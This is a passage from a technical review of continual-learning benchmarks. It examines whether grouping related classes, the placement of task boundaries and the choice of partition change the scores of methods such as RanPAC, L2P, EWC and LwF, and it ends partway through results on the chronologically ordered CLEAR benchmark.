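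A theme can also help at test time. Each class belongs to exactly one task, so the probability that image $x$ shows class $c$ of task $t$ is

$$P(c \mid x) = P(t \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, t).$$

A class-incremental benchmark withholds the task label, so the model has to recognise the task and then choose among that task's classes. If one task contains only handwritten digits and another only photographs of animals, the look of the image is almost enough to identify the task, and the model still gets much of the information in the withheld label.

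Mixing the classes makes the task harder to recognise but makes the classes within it easier to tell apart, because a digit 7, a dog and an aeroplane look nothing alike. The effect on a method's score depends on which of these two problems the method handles badly, so mixed tasks do not necessarily lower every score.

### Three arrangements of the classes

Li and colleagues define three ways to build a sequence of tasks and rate how similar the classes are within and between tasks.

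| Arrangement | How the tasks are made | Classes within a task | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Split one dataset | similar | similar |
| Cross-domain | Use a different dataset for each task | similar | dissimilar |
| Category-randomized | Pool the classes of several datasets, shuffle them and deal them into tasks | dissimilar | dissimilar |

The comparison of the cross-domain and category-randomized arrangements used five datasets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10 (photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), SVHN (house numbers) and notMNIST (printed letters). All fifty classes stay separate, so a model must label a handwritten 3 differently from a 3 in a house number.

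The rating of mixed tasks as dissimilar from one another is correct for their classes but not for their kinds of image. If the fifty classes are shuffled and split into five tasks of ten, each task contains classes from 4.6 of the five datasets on average, so every task looks much like the whole collection. With one dataset per task, the kind of image changes completely at every boundary. Mixing therefore removes both the similarity within each task and most of the change between tasks, so comparing the two arrangements can't show which of these matters.

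### The usual CIFAR-100 split is already random

The claim that benchmarks nearly always group related classes doesn't fit CIFAR-100, whose classes are commonly shuffled before they are split into tasks. According to *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, the common procedure shuffles them with random seed 1993, so papers that follow it test on the same class order. *RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) also used this seed for its main experiments, and added two others to measure variation.

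The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 groups of five, such as five kinds of tree, which gives 200 pairs of closely related classes. A random division into ten tasks puts only about 18 of these pairs in the same task, on average. The trait shared by all the classes in a task is that they come from small colour photographs, which is also true of every other task. This trait therefore can't help a model recognise the task, and it gives no special help with that task's classes.

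Some datasets have related classes in every task. CUB has 200 bird species, so every task contains only birds, however a researcher shuffles the species. The version of VTAB that McDonnell and colleagues used has 50 classes in five tasks, each from a different domain, much like the cross-domain arrangement. If related classes gave prompt methods a large advantage, these methods should do well on both datasets. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. The simplest method in it keeps a pretrained network frozen and gives each image the class whose average features are closest to the image's own.

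| Dataset | Classes in a task | Class averages, no adaptation | L2P | DualPrompt | RanPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | random everyday objects | 83.4 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-R | random objects in many styles | 61.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 77.9 |
| CUB | only birds | 85.1 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 90.3 |
| VTAB | one domain | 88.4 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 92.2 |

The prompt methods beat the class averages on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, where tasks mix unrelated objects, but do worse on CUB and VTAB, where the classes are most alike. The shortcut argument implies the opposite, but this is weak evidence against it because the datasets also differ in size and difficulty. VTAB has only 1,796 training images, which may be too few to train prompts well.

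Li and colleagues did not include the traditional arrangement in their comparison of semantic structure. Their results show what happens when a benchmark changes from one dataset per task to mixed tasks, but they don't show that scores on randomly split CIFAR-100 are too high.

### Which methods lost accuracy

The table gives last accuracy in per cent for each arrangement, with the standard deviation across random seeds. LUCIR is a replay method that rescales the network's outputs to reduce the bias towards new classes. InfLoRA and SD-LoRA keep a pretrained network frozen and learn small low-rank updates (built from a few directions) to its weights.

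| Method | Stores old images | One dataset per task | Mixed tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | no | 87.10 ± 0.07 | 58.02 ± 4.16 | −29.08 |
| InfLoRA | no | 83.67 ± 0.93 | 57.13 ± 9.25 | −26.54 |
| DualPrompt | no | 73.53 ± 1.52 | 52.81 ± 2.03 | −20.72 |
| LUCIR | yes | 66.69 ± 0.67 | 49.51 ± 6.03 | −17.18 |
| L2P | no | 64.69 ± 0.68 | 47.59 ± 1.86 | −17.10 |
| CODA-Prompt | no | 71.54 ± 1.87 | 55.35 ± 5.59 | −16.19 |
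| WA | yes | 83.56 ± 0.40 | 71.51 ± 4.22 | −12.05 |
| RAPF | no | 87.88 ± 0.12 | 80.40 ± 1.57 | −7.48 |
| GPM | no | 69.87 ± 1.09 | 62.51 ± 4.59 | −7.36 |
| TRGP | no | 60.43 ± 0.78 | 54.20 ± 4.44 | −6.23 |
| BiC | yes | 51.64 ± 0.75 | 47.54 ± 10.34 | −4.10 |
| ER-AML | yes | 84.11 ± 0.38 | 80.12 ± 0.96 | −3.99 |
| ER-ACE | yes | 85.85 ± 0.45 | 82.69 ± 0.53 | −3.16 |
| OCM | yes | 83.72 ± 0.64 | 81.40 ± 3.44 | −2.32 |
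| API | no | 62.85 ± 3.55 | 62.48 ± 1.88 | −0.37 |
| iCaRL | yes | 81.18 ± 0.88 | 81.79 ± 1.66 | +0.61 |
| EWC | no | 26.24 ± 4.93 | 28.70 ± 5.88 | +2.46 |
| SD-LoRA | no | 69.03 ± 1.33 | 73.39 ± 9.60 | +4.36 |
| LwF | no | 39.79 ± 4.55 | 54.86 ± 5.45 | +15.07 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | no | 52.94 ± 3.14 | 76.78 ± 6.17 | +23.84 |

Fifteen of the twenty entries lost accuracy on mixed tasks and five gained. The median change was a loss of about five points, but the differences between methods were much larger. Grouping related classes therefore inflates the scores of some methods, but not of methods in general. The eight methods that use pretrained models lost 11 points on average, and the twelve trained from scratch lost three. In the single-pass test, by contrast, the methods trained from scratch did badly.

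Several of the smaller changes could be chance, including SD-LoRA's and EWC's gains and BiC's loss of four points, since BiC's results with mixed tasks vary by ten points between runs. (Li and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points for EWC in their text, but the two accuracies differ by only 2.46.) The losses for RanPAC, DualPrompt and InfLoRA are almost certainly real. RanPAC's is seven times the larger of its two standard deviations, DualPrompt's is ten times, and InfLoRA's is nearly three times.

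The ranking changes too. RanPAC falls from second with one dataset per task to eleventh with mixed tasks, while MoE-Adapter4CL rises from seventeenth to sixth. ER-ACE, which trains its network from scratch, ranks first on the mixed tasks.

### Hard comparisons that cross a task boundary

Li and colleagues attribute the losses of L2P and DualPrompt to the fact that each task's prompts must serve unrelated classes, and so suit none of those classes well. This follows from the inequality above and may be part of the explanation.

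Mixing also changes which classes the network can compare during training, and this could explain the same losses. The hardest distinctions are between classes of the same dataset, such as cat and dog or 3 and 8. Five datasets of ten classes contain 225 such pairs. With one dataset per task, both classes of every pair are in the same task, so the network can compare their images directly. When the fifty classes are assigned to five tasks at random, a given pair shares a task with probability 9/49, so only about 41 pairs end up in the same task. A method that stores no images has to separate the remaining pairs, roughly 184, without training on both classes at once.

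Van de Ven and colleagues identified this difficulty in EWC. It would explain why the three prompt methods, which store no images, lose so much, and why iCaRL, ER-ACE, ER-AML and OCM, which can use their buffers to compare old and new classes, change little. RAPF also stores no images but loses only 7.5 points, possibly because it adjusts classes that are similar in meaning using the text side of CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions.

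Replay doesn't protect every method, however. The seven methods that store images lost six points on average, about the same as the rest, because WA lost 12 and LUCIR lost 17. WA's bias correction multiplies the output weights of all new classes by one common factor. BiC also fits one scale and one offset for all of them. A single correction probably suits a task of ten digits better than a mixture of digits, clothes and animals. That would be a case of the shortcut that Li and colleagues describe. iCaRL compares an image with the average of each class separately, so it needs no such correction, and it barely changed. This explanation doesn't account for LUCIR's loss, since LUCIR rebalances its outputs differently.

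If the mechanism is a compromise in the prompts, improving these methods would require separate adaptations for different kinds of class. If it is a missing comparison, they would need some record of old classes to compare with new ones. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but a count of the errors would distinguish the two explanations. If the model mostly confuses cats with dogs from another task, the cause is the missing comparison, and if it already performs badly on each task just after learning it, the cause is the compromise.

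### Why some methods improved

LwF gained 15 points on mixed tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that its penalty keeps the network from specialising too much in patterns specific to one task. A simpler explanation is that mixed tasks differ less from one another. LwF protects old classes only through the old network's recorded outputs for the new images. If the old network was trained only on handwritten digits and the new images show clothes, those outputs contain little useful information about digits. In mixed tasks, the new images nearly always include some that are similar to the old ones, so the outputs contain more information about the old classes. The EWC result is consistent with this explanation, since EWC uses no outputs on new images and its gain is within the variation between runs.

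Methods that keep tasks apart can do worse when the tasks differ less. InfLoRA restricts its updates to directions that earlier tasks did not use. Many directions may remain free when each task brings a different kind of image, but when all the tasks contain similar mixtures, a new task needs directions that earlier tasks have already used, which leaves little room to learn. SD-LoRA can reuse its earlier directions for similar images because it keeps them and adjusts how strongly it uses each one. This would explain why InfLoRA lost 27 points while SD-LoRA gained four, although both add low-rank updates to a frozen network. If the cause were a compromise between unrelated classes, it should have hurt both methods.

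MoE-Adapter4CL improved most, by 24 points. Its router chooses which added modules, called experts, process each image. Li and colleagues think the router assigns different experts to different kinds of class within a mixed task, but they do not report which experts processed which images, so this explanation is untested. They also say the design was meant for differences between tasks. Those differences are largest with one dataset per task, so its 53% in that arrangement is hard to understand. An unusually low starting score could account for much of the gain.

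### RanPAC's loss cannot come from its random projection

RanPAC lost more than any other method, and Li and colleagues blame its fixed random layer, which they say struggles to produce distinct features for unrelated classes in the same task. The method's own equations rule this out. Let $h_n$ be the list of random features for training image $n$, and let $y_n$ be a list with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. RanPAC keeps two running sums over all the images it has seen:

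$$G = \sum_n h_n h_n^\top, \qquad C = \sum_n h_n y_n^\top.$$

After the last task, it computes the classifier's weights as

$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a number that keeps the weights from growing too large. The random layer never changes, so it gives an image the same features whichever task the image arrives in. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so both arrangements of the same fifty classes should give the same $G$ and $C$. With the same $\lambda$, they would give the same classifier.

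McDonnell and colleagues confirmed this by experiment. When they ran RanPAC without its adaptation step, three random assignments of classes to tasks gave identical final accuracy on datasets whose classes were all the same size and nearly identical accuracy on the rest. Dividing a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks did not change final accuracy either.

Two steps in the full RanPAC method depend on the order of the tasks. RanPAC trains a small set of extra parameters on the first task and freezes them before it starts the sums. It also chooses $\lambda$ again after every task by trying 17 values from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{8}$ on a held-out fifth of that task's images, so the final $\lambda$ depends on the last task.

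Neither step obviously explains a loss of 29 points. McDonnell and colleagues train on the first task because its images may represent the later ones better than the pretraining data do, and they expect less benefit when the data change a lot between tasks. By that reasoning, a mixed first task, with classes from nearly every dataset, should prepare the model better than a first task made of one dataset. A mixed last task should likewise give a more suitable $\lambda$. In their seven class-incremental tests, the loss from leaving out the adaptation ranged from nothing on VTAB to 11.5 points on a dataset of car models. To account for a loss of 29 points, the adaptation would therefore have to damage the features, not just fail to improve them.

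That is possible. On VTAB, one form of adaptation failed badly with one of the two pretrained networks. RanPAC's variation between runs also rose from 0.07 points with one dataset per task to 4.16 with mixed tasks. The sums can't produce such variation, so something that depends on the assignment of classes must have affected the results. It could be the adaptation, the choice of $\lambda$, the way the benchmark computes accuracy or a detail of the implementation. Repeating the comparison without the adaptation and with a fixed $\lambda$ would help find the cause. The measured loss isn't evidence that RanPAC relies on related classes.

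### How much each dataset counts

Mixing may also change how much each dataset contributes to the score. SVHN has 26,032 test images, while CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have 10,000 each. Last accuracy is a mean over tasks, and every task counts equally, according to the documentation of LibContinual, the software Li and colleagues built for these experiments.

With one dataset per task, each dataset contributes a fifth of the score, regardless of how many test images it has. In a mixed task, accuracy is calculated over all the test images together, so larger datasets count for more. A task with two classes from each dataset would have about 5,200 test images from SVHN and 2,000 from each of three of the other datasets. SVHN would then supply 46% of the test images from these four datasets, compared with a quarter of their combined weight when each task uses one dataset.

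The change in weights alone could lower the score of a method that recognises house numbers badly, even if its predictions stayed the same. RanPAC scores 87.10% with one dataset per task, so its error averages 12.9 points over the five datasets and adds up to 64.5 points. If all of that error were in SVHN, and SVHN made up 46% of the mixed test, the score would fall to about 70%. The change in weights could therefore explain at most about 17 points of RanPAC's 29-point drop, and probably far fewer, since a method is unlikely to make all its mistakes on one dataset.

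A method that does better on house numbers than on the other datasets would gain from the same change. Some of the differences between methods in the table may therefore reflect which images each method classifies well. The summary page that Li and colleagues published with the software also defines a last accuracy measured on the pooled test images of all tasks. Under that definition, each dataset's weight would be the same in both arrangements, which would remove the problem. The paper uses the mean over tasks, but reporting accuracy for each dataset would show how much the weights matter.

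### Similarity between tasks and the order of tasks

Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, argue that researchers can't cleanly vary task order independently of task similarity. They cite Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), who showed that the preceding tasks determine whether high similarity increases or reduces forgetting. Lin and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for expected forgetting that depend on both similarity and order. A benchmark with similar tasks is therefore not always easy.

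Tasks can be similar in the features they use or in how they turn those features into answers, and Hiratani (2024) is among the theorists who separate the two. In the benchmark that pools five datasets, MNIST and SVHN both contain the digits 0 to 9, so a network can use some of the same features for both, but it must give a different answer for a handwritten 3 than for a 3 on a house. Similar features make the second dataset faster to learn but also make the two kinds of 3 easier to confuse.

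Korte and colleagues tested the effects of order and similarity in a small artificial experiment without images. A two-layer student network learned to reproduce the outputs of a smaller teacher network, whose weights moved gradually along a path. This produced a continuous stream that the researchers could control. The student trained with a standard optimiser and no protection against forgetting.

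When the teacher's weights moved further, making different parts of the stream less alike, the student's final error rose over the whole stream. Reversing the order of the tasks also reversed the pattern of what the student forgot. Presenting the tasks in random order removed the connection between a task's original place in the stream and how well the student retained it. The result supports the idea, also suggested by LwF's gain, that a smaller change between tasks can help a network with little protection against forgetting. But a toy network can't show how large the effect is on photographs, and the experiment did not compare related classes with mixed ones. Korte and colleagues also found that the pattern of forgetting depends on how finely the stream is divided into tasks.

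Task order may also affect the results for the five datasets. With one dataset per task, ER-ACE's average accuracy is 81.76%, lower than its last accuracy of 85.85%, although average accuracy is usually the higher of the two. The sequence probably began with a difficult dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and easier ones later raised the mean, but Li and colleagues do not give the order. In mixed tasks, easy and difficult classes are spread over the sequence, and ER-ACE's average accuracy rises by 6.71 points while its last accuracy falls by 3.16 points. Li and colleagues interpret the rise in average accuracy as hiding a decline at the end, but the change in when the difficult classes arrive could produce the same pattern.

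A cleaner test of related classes would use a single dataset. A researcher could divide CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, once by its 20 groups of related classes and once at random. One task would contain five kinds of tree in the grouped version, and perhaps a tree, a fish, a lorry, a chair and a bear in the random one. Both versions would have the same images, number of classes per task and weight for each class in the score. Any loss of accuracy from random mixing would then come from how the classes were grouped, not from a change in the kind of image between tasks. A method that did much better on the grouped version would be using the kind of shortcut that Li and colleagues describe, or benefiting from direct comparisons between related classes, and its errors could show which.

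## How the placing of task boundaries changes the score

Real-world data rarely arrive divided into tasks. A camera on a car records one continuous stream, so a researcher who wants to measure forgetting on it has to decide where each task ends. CIFAR-100 has no natural boundaries either, so one researcher splits it into ten tasks of ten classes and another into 50 tasks of two. This choice can change a score more than the choice of method does.

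### The stream, the cut and the learner

Korte and colleagues separate three things that affect a reported score. The stream is the data in the order they arrive. The cut is the set of boundaries that divides the stream into tasks. The learner is the network, its training method and everything it has learned so far.

How similar the tasks in a benchmark are depends partly on where the boundaries are placed. Suppose a stream of street photographs runs from July to January. With one boundary in October, the two tasks look very different from each other, and each contains a lot of change. With a boundary every midnight, neighbouring tasks look almost the same and hardly anything changes within a task, even though the photographs and their order are identical. Similarity also depends on the network, since one network may use the same features for snow and sand while another separates them.

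Korte and colleagues checked what 14 benchmarks specify about these properties. All of them specify whether the model receives a task label. Only one, a collection of robot tasks called LIBERO, specifies which factors stay fixed and which vary in each group of tasks. For CIFAR-100, papers use from 2 to 50 classes per task, and many redraw the classes for each run, so results from two papers on the same benchmark may come from different task sequences.

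### One path cut into 5, 10 or 50 tasks

Their experiment with a student network that imitates a gradually changing teacher also tested how the division into tasks affects the student's error. The teacher's 1,474 weights moved along a fixed path from time 0 to time 1. For a stream of $N$ tasks, they stopped the teacher at $N$ evenly spaced points, fed it random inputs and used its outputs as the correct answers. The student always received 10,000 training examples in total, or 2,000 per task with 5 tasks, 1,000 with 10 and 200 with 50. It trained for ten epochs on each task, and after the last task they measured its error on every task. They repeated this with five different starting networks.

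Splitting the path into smaller tasks made the student's errors more uneven. Its error was higher on the parts of the path that least resembled the end and lower on the parts that most resembled it, even when those parts came much earlier.

Each task in the three cuts shows the teacher at a single point, so a student with five tasks never sees the teacher between those five points. The cut also determines how much data the student can shuffle and revisit during its ten epochs, which is 2,000 examples in one case and 200 in another. Training for many epochs on a stream with no boundaries is joint training. The offline access a benchmark gives therefore depends on the size of its tasks as well as the number of epochs.

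### The same answers, different forgetting scores

The placement of task boundaries can change a score even when it has no effect on the model. Suppose a network trains in one pass over a stream divided into four equal blocks, using a method that ignores the boundaries. The researcher saves a copy of the network after each block and tests it on all the blocks seen so far.

| After training on | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
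|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| Block 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Block 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | – |
| Block 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If each block is a task, accuracy on the first three drops by 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, so forgetting, the average drop, is 0.40. If the researcher instead draws a single boundary in the middle of the stream, the first task is blocks 1 and 2. The network's accuracy on that task is (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75 when the task ends and (0.40 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.45 at the end of the stream. Forgetting is now 0.30, even though the same network gives the same answer to every test image.

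The second score is lower because the network had already forgotten part of block 1 by the time the researcher first measured the task. Forgetting within a task never enters the formula. Boundaries in other places give a wider range:

| Tasks | Forgetting | Last accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 1–2, 3–4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 1, 2–4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
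| 1–3, 4 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Korte and colleagues predict that when training does not use the task boundaries, moving them changes forgetting but not accuracy. The prediction holds for accuracy over all test images, which is 0.60 in every row. Last accuracy does change in the two lower rows, because it gives each task equal weight and the tasks there have different sizes.

Most continual learning methods use the task boundaries. When a task ends, EWC estimates which weights matter for it, and many replay methods choose which images to keep. LwF records the old network's outputs before the next task starts. For these methods, moving a boundary changes both the trained network and how researchers measure it.

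### Network traffic in windows of 9, 30 and 44 days

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested this on 40 weeks of traffic records from a Czech university's internet provider, using the 100 addresses with the most data. A small transformer, a network that processes sequences, used two days of measurements to predict the average duration feature for the next ten minutes. The researchers cut the 40 weeks into windows of 9, 30 or 44 days, giving 31, 9 or 6 full tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so each task starts two weekdays later than the one before.

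They compared plain fine-tuning with replay, EWC and LwF. Write $M_{i,j}$ for the error on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Because a lower error is better, they turned the usual formulas around:

$$f_j = M_{T,j} - \min_{j \le k < T} M_{k,j}, \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(M_{j,j} - M_{T,j}\right).$$

Forgetting is the average of $f_j$ over the earlier tasks. BWT (backward transfer) is positive when later training improves predictions on earlier tasks. The table gives mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, for each window length in days.

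| Measure | Window | Fine-tuning | Replay | EWC | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 9 | 12.58 | 13.04 | 13.43 | 12.57 |
| Error | 30 | 10.58 | 10.88 | 10.77 | 10.52 |
| Error | 44 | 30.38 | 30.88 | 26.95 | 27.04 |
| Forgetting | 9 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Forgetting | 30 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Forgetting | 44 | 5.71 | 2.15 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| BWT | 9 | 0.36 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
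| BWT | 30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| BWT | 44 | −5.65 | −1.95 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

With 30-day windows, plain fine-tuning forgets almost nothing, and special methods seem hardly worth using. With 44-day windows, fine-tuning forgets far more than any other method, while EWC and LwF end up slightly better on old tasks than they ever were before. EWC has the highest error of the four methods at 9 days and the lowest at 44. However, the differences at 9 and 30 days are small, and the table has no measure of variation between repeated runs, so only the 44-day gaps are large enough to rely on.

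Filat and colleagues divided the target by the largest value in each task's training data, so moving a task boundary can change the scale of the error. Longer windows usually contain higher peaks, which should make the scaled error smaller, so the scaling probably doesn't explain why the error nearly tripled at 44 days. They also describe the training budget as fixed, but they stopped training on each task once the validation error had not improved for ten epochs, so the number of updates may have differed between window lengths. Comparisons between methods within one window length are therefore safer than comparisons between lengths.

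### A measure of how fragile a cut is

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a cut before training any model. It starts from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one dataset would have to move to match those in another. For each cut they collect two sets of distances:

- the distances between neighbouring tasks, which describe how abruptly the data change at the boundaries;
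- the distances between tasks further apart, which describe how far old patterns return.

For two cuts $\tau$ and $\sigma$, let $D_{\mathrm{pl}}$ be the difference between their sets of neighbouring distances and $D_{\mathrm{st}}$ the difference between their sets of longer-range distances. The overall difference is

$$D(\tau,\sigma) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{pl}}(\tau,\sigma)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{st}}(\tau,\sigma)^2}.$$

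Boundary-profile sensitivity (BPS) is the average of $D$ between a cut and versions of it in which every boundary moves at random by up to a day. A high value means that small shifts produce noticeably different tasks. This can happen when a boundary lies close to a sudden change in traffic, because a shift of a few hours can move the change from one task to another.

BPS fell as the windows got longer, from 0.12 for 9-day windows to 0.08 for 30-day windows and 0.06 for 44-day windows. With all boundaries moved by two days, the values were 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05. Part of this decline follows from the definition of BPS, because a one-day shift affects 11% of a 9-day window but 2% of a 44-day window.

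The 44-day cut has the lowest BPS of the three, but its errors are the outliers, so a low BPS doesn't mean that a cut gives typical results. The overall difference $D$ doesn't predict the scores either. It is smallest, at 0.75, between the 30-day and 44-day cuts, whose errors differ almost threefold, and larger, at 0.85, between the 9-day and 30-day cuts, whose errors are close. BPS can indicate that moving a boundary slightly will change the tasks, but these results give no evidence that it predicts how much a model's score will change.

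### Fewer classes in each task

Studies on image benchmarks most commonly change task boundaries by varying the number of classes per task. In the study that introduced RanDumb, Prabhu and colleagues tested methods for pretrained networks at their original settings, with two classes in the first task and one in each later task. The next table compares the last accuracy (in per cent) from that study on CIFAR-100 with results for larger tasks from *CLARE* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026).

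| Method | 10 classes per task | 5 classes per task | 1 class per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 79.19 | 79.93 | 2.4 |
| DualPrompt | 84.89 | 81.15 | 2.3 |
| CODA-Prompt | 86.44 | 81.96 | 2.6 |

The two studies used the same type of network, and their different pretraining can't explain a drop of about 80 points. With the same network as in the last column, classifying by class averages scored 78.3% and RanPAC scored 88.2%, because both methods use running statistics for each class, which hardly depend on how the classes are divided into tasks. Prabhu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that do not generalise to later classes.

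The training error may offer a simpler explanation. If a method compares each image only with the classes of the current task, a task with one class has only one possible answer. The network gives that answer a probability of 1, so the error is $-\log 1 = 0$ and the network has nothing to learn from. If the method compares the image with all the classes seen so far, training pushes the network towards giving every image the current task's label, because the task contains no other. A network that recognised only two or three of the 100 classes would get about 2 to 3% accuracy. The original settings were also designed for larger tasks, so tuning might recover some of the lost accuracy.

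Less extreme changes to task boundaries also change how methods rank. Fu and colleagues divided the 200 classes of ImageNet-R into 10, 20 or 50 tasks. APER-Adapter trains a small set of added weights on the first task, freezes them, and classifies by class averages. CLARE, their own method, lets each task change only a few weights that earlier tasks have not used.

| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
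|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 79.73 | 77.73 | 76.52 |
| SD-LoRA | 77.34 | 75.26 | 63.28 |
| EASE | 76.17 | 74.62 | 70.63 |
| InfLoRA | 75.65 | 71.01 | 62.62 |
| L2P | 69.77 | 55.78 | 63.45 |
| APER-Adapter | 67.95 | 64.33 | 64.83 |

SD-LoRA beats APER-Adapter by nine points with 10 tasks but trails it by 1.5 points with 50. APER-Adapter stops adapting after the first task, so it has little left to forget and a longer sequence lowers its score only slightly. L2P scores higher with 50 tasks than with 20, which suggests that the settings of individual runs also affect the score.

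The number of tasks doesn't always make much difference. *Bi-CRCL* (2026), which tests continual learning on medical images, divided one dataset into eight tasks instead of four, and performance changed only marginally. But halving the size of each task is a much smaller change than reducing it from ten classes to one.

### What goes into each task

Two ways of splitting a dataset into the same number of tasks can give very different results, depending on which data share a task. *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning* (Jhajj and Lin, 2025) tested this on a knowledge graph, a collection of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". The graph had 272,115 training facts and 237 types of relation. The model learns a list of numbers for each entity and relation, so that the numbers for Paris plus those for "capital of" come close to the numbers for France.

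They divided the facts into four tasks in two ways. The first put all facts with the same relation in the same task, so each task had about 59 relations. The second split the facts at random, so most relations appeared in every task. The table gives forgetting in per cent and the final mean reciprocal rank (MRR), a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the model ranks the correct answer nearer the top. Both are averages over five runs.

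| Method | Forgetting, by relation | MRR, by relation | Forgetting, random | MRR, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.62 | 0.206 | 2.81 | 0.277 |
| EWC, weak penalty ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 10.44 | 0.229 | 2.88 | 0.270 |
| EWC, medium penalty ($\lambda$ = 1) | 7.51 | 0.250 | 3.88 | 0.244 |
| EWC, strong penalty ($\lambda$ = 10) | 6.85 | 0.242 | 5.08 | 0.222 |

Without EWC, the model forgot 9.8 points more when tasks were grouped by relation than when they were split at random. The partition also determines whether EWC helps. It cuts forgetting by almost half on relation-based tasks, but on random tasks it nearly doubles forgetting and lowers the final score. Jhajj and Lin suggest that effective methods can generalise across partitions, because a strong EWC penalty shrinks the gap in forgetting between the two partitions from 9.8 points to 1.8. However, part of the gap closes because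 EWC makes the results on random tasks worse.

Grouping related data made this benchmark harder, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues expect. An important difference between the two experiments is that random tasks in the graph share relations, so the model keeps practising old material. But in class-incremental learning an old class never returns, however the researcher groups the classes.

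In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept the class-incremental rule and tried all $6!/(2!)^3 = 90$ ways to divide six classes into three ordered tasks of two. They compared the full range of accuracies with the range from the three random seeds that papers commonly use. The table shows results on six classes of CIFAR-100.

| Method | Lowest of 90 | Highest of 90 | Range from three seeds |
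|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50 | 39.00 | 26.17–27.50 |
| MEMO | 21.83 | 56.67 | 36.50–51.17 |
| L2P | 71.83 | 92.50 | 83.83–87.33 |
| RanPAC | 98.50 | 98.83 | 98.67–98.83 |

For L2P, the best cut scores 21 points above the worst, but judging by the three seeds, the range is less than four points. RanPAC hardly changes. 100 classes can be cut into ten tasks in about $10^{92}$ ways, too many to test, and an average over three seeds may miss both the best and the worst cases. Six classes are very few, though, and a single unlucky pairing may matter less in a sequence of 100. Fu and colleagues report one sign that the problem persists at larger scale. On a benchmark of 1,000 classes in 100 tasks, SD-LoRA scored 28.15% with the class order in their main table, but averaged 13.27% over three orders, with a standard deviation of 12.83 points.

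Lai and colleagues found that most methods were more accurate when neighbouring tasks contained similar classes, such as apples in one task and pears in the next. Putting both in the same task made the sequence harder. This again conflicts with the claim that related classes within a task inflate scores, although Li and colleagues tested groupings by dataset, while Lai and colleagues measured similarity between individual classes.

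### What "overstate" means when the cut is a choice

A benchmark score overstates performance if the method would score lower with tasks divided to match the deployed system's learning schedule. A company that updates its traffic forecaster every month should look at the 30-day results, because the 44-day benchmark would greatly understate how well plain fine-tuning works for it. A company that updates every six weeks could overestimate fine-tuning by relying on the 30-day benchmark. Prompt methods may be a good choice for a shop that adds ten products at a time but useless, at least with their usual settings, for one that adds them one by one.

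Removing one of the three conditions that Li and colleagues criticise therefore doesn't give a single corrected score. The way a dataset is divided into tasks also changes how strong each condition is. Offline access to CIFAR-100 means repeated training on 5,000 images at a time when there are ten tasks, but on 500 images of a single class when there are 100.

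## Results on naturally ordered data, and ways benchmarks are harder than real streams

CIFAR-100 has no natural order, so every task sequence researchers make from it is artificial. Photographs posted online carry dates, and since 2021 several groups have used those dates to build streams in chronological order. On these streams, some standard scores are too high, but forgetting can be much milder than on CIFAR-100.

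### CLEAR and the test on the following period

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, sorted 7.8 million Flickr photographs from 2004 to 2014 by upload date and divided them into 11 periods of about 700,000 photographs each. In each of the last ten periods, they labelled 300 images for each of 11 classes. Ten of the classes, such as computers, cameras and dresses, change in appearance over the years, and the eleventh is a background class. Every period has the same classes, so the benchmark tests domain-incremental learning.

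Researchers usually test a network on images from the same period as its latest training images. Lin and colleagues argue that this overestimates a deployed system, which trains today and has to label tomorrow's images. They measured three things:

- **Same period:** the network trains on 70% of a period's labelled images and labels the other 30%.
- **Next period:** the same network labels test images from the following period.
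- **Next period, all images:** the network trains on all of a period's labelled images and then labels all those of the following period, which become its next training data.

The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the periods, for networks trained from scratch. The last column comes from the 70% version and shows later networks' accuracy on earlier periods. GDumb trains a fresh network on the stored images each time.

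| Method | Same period | Next period | Next period, all images | Earlier periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 77.8 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| ER | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| EWC | 76.6 | 74.3 | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| A-GEM | 76.2 | 73.6 | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 68.9 |

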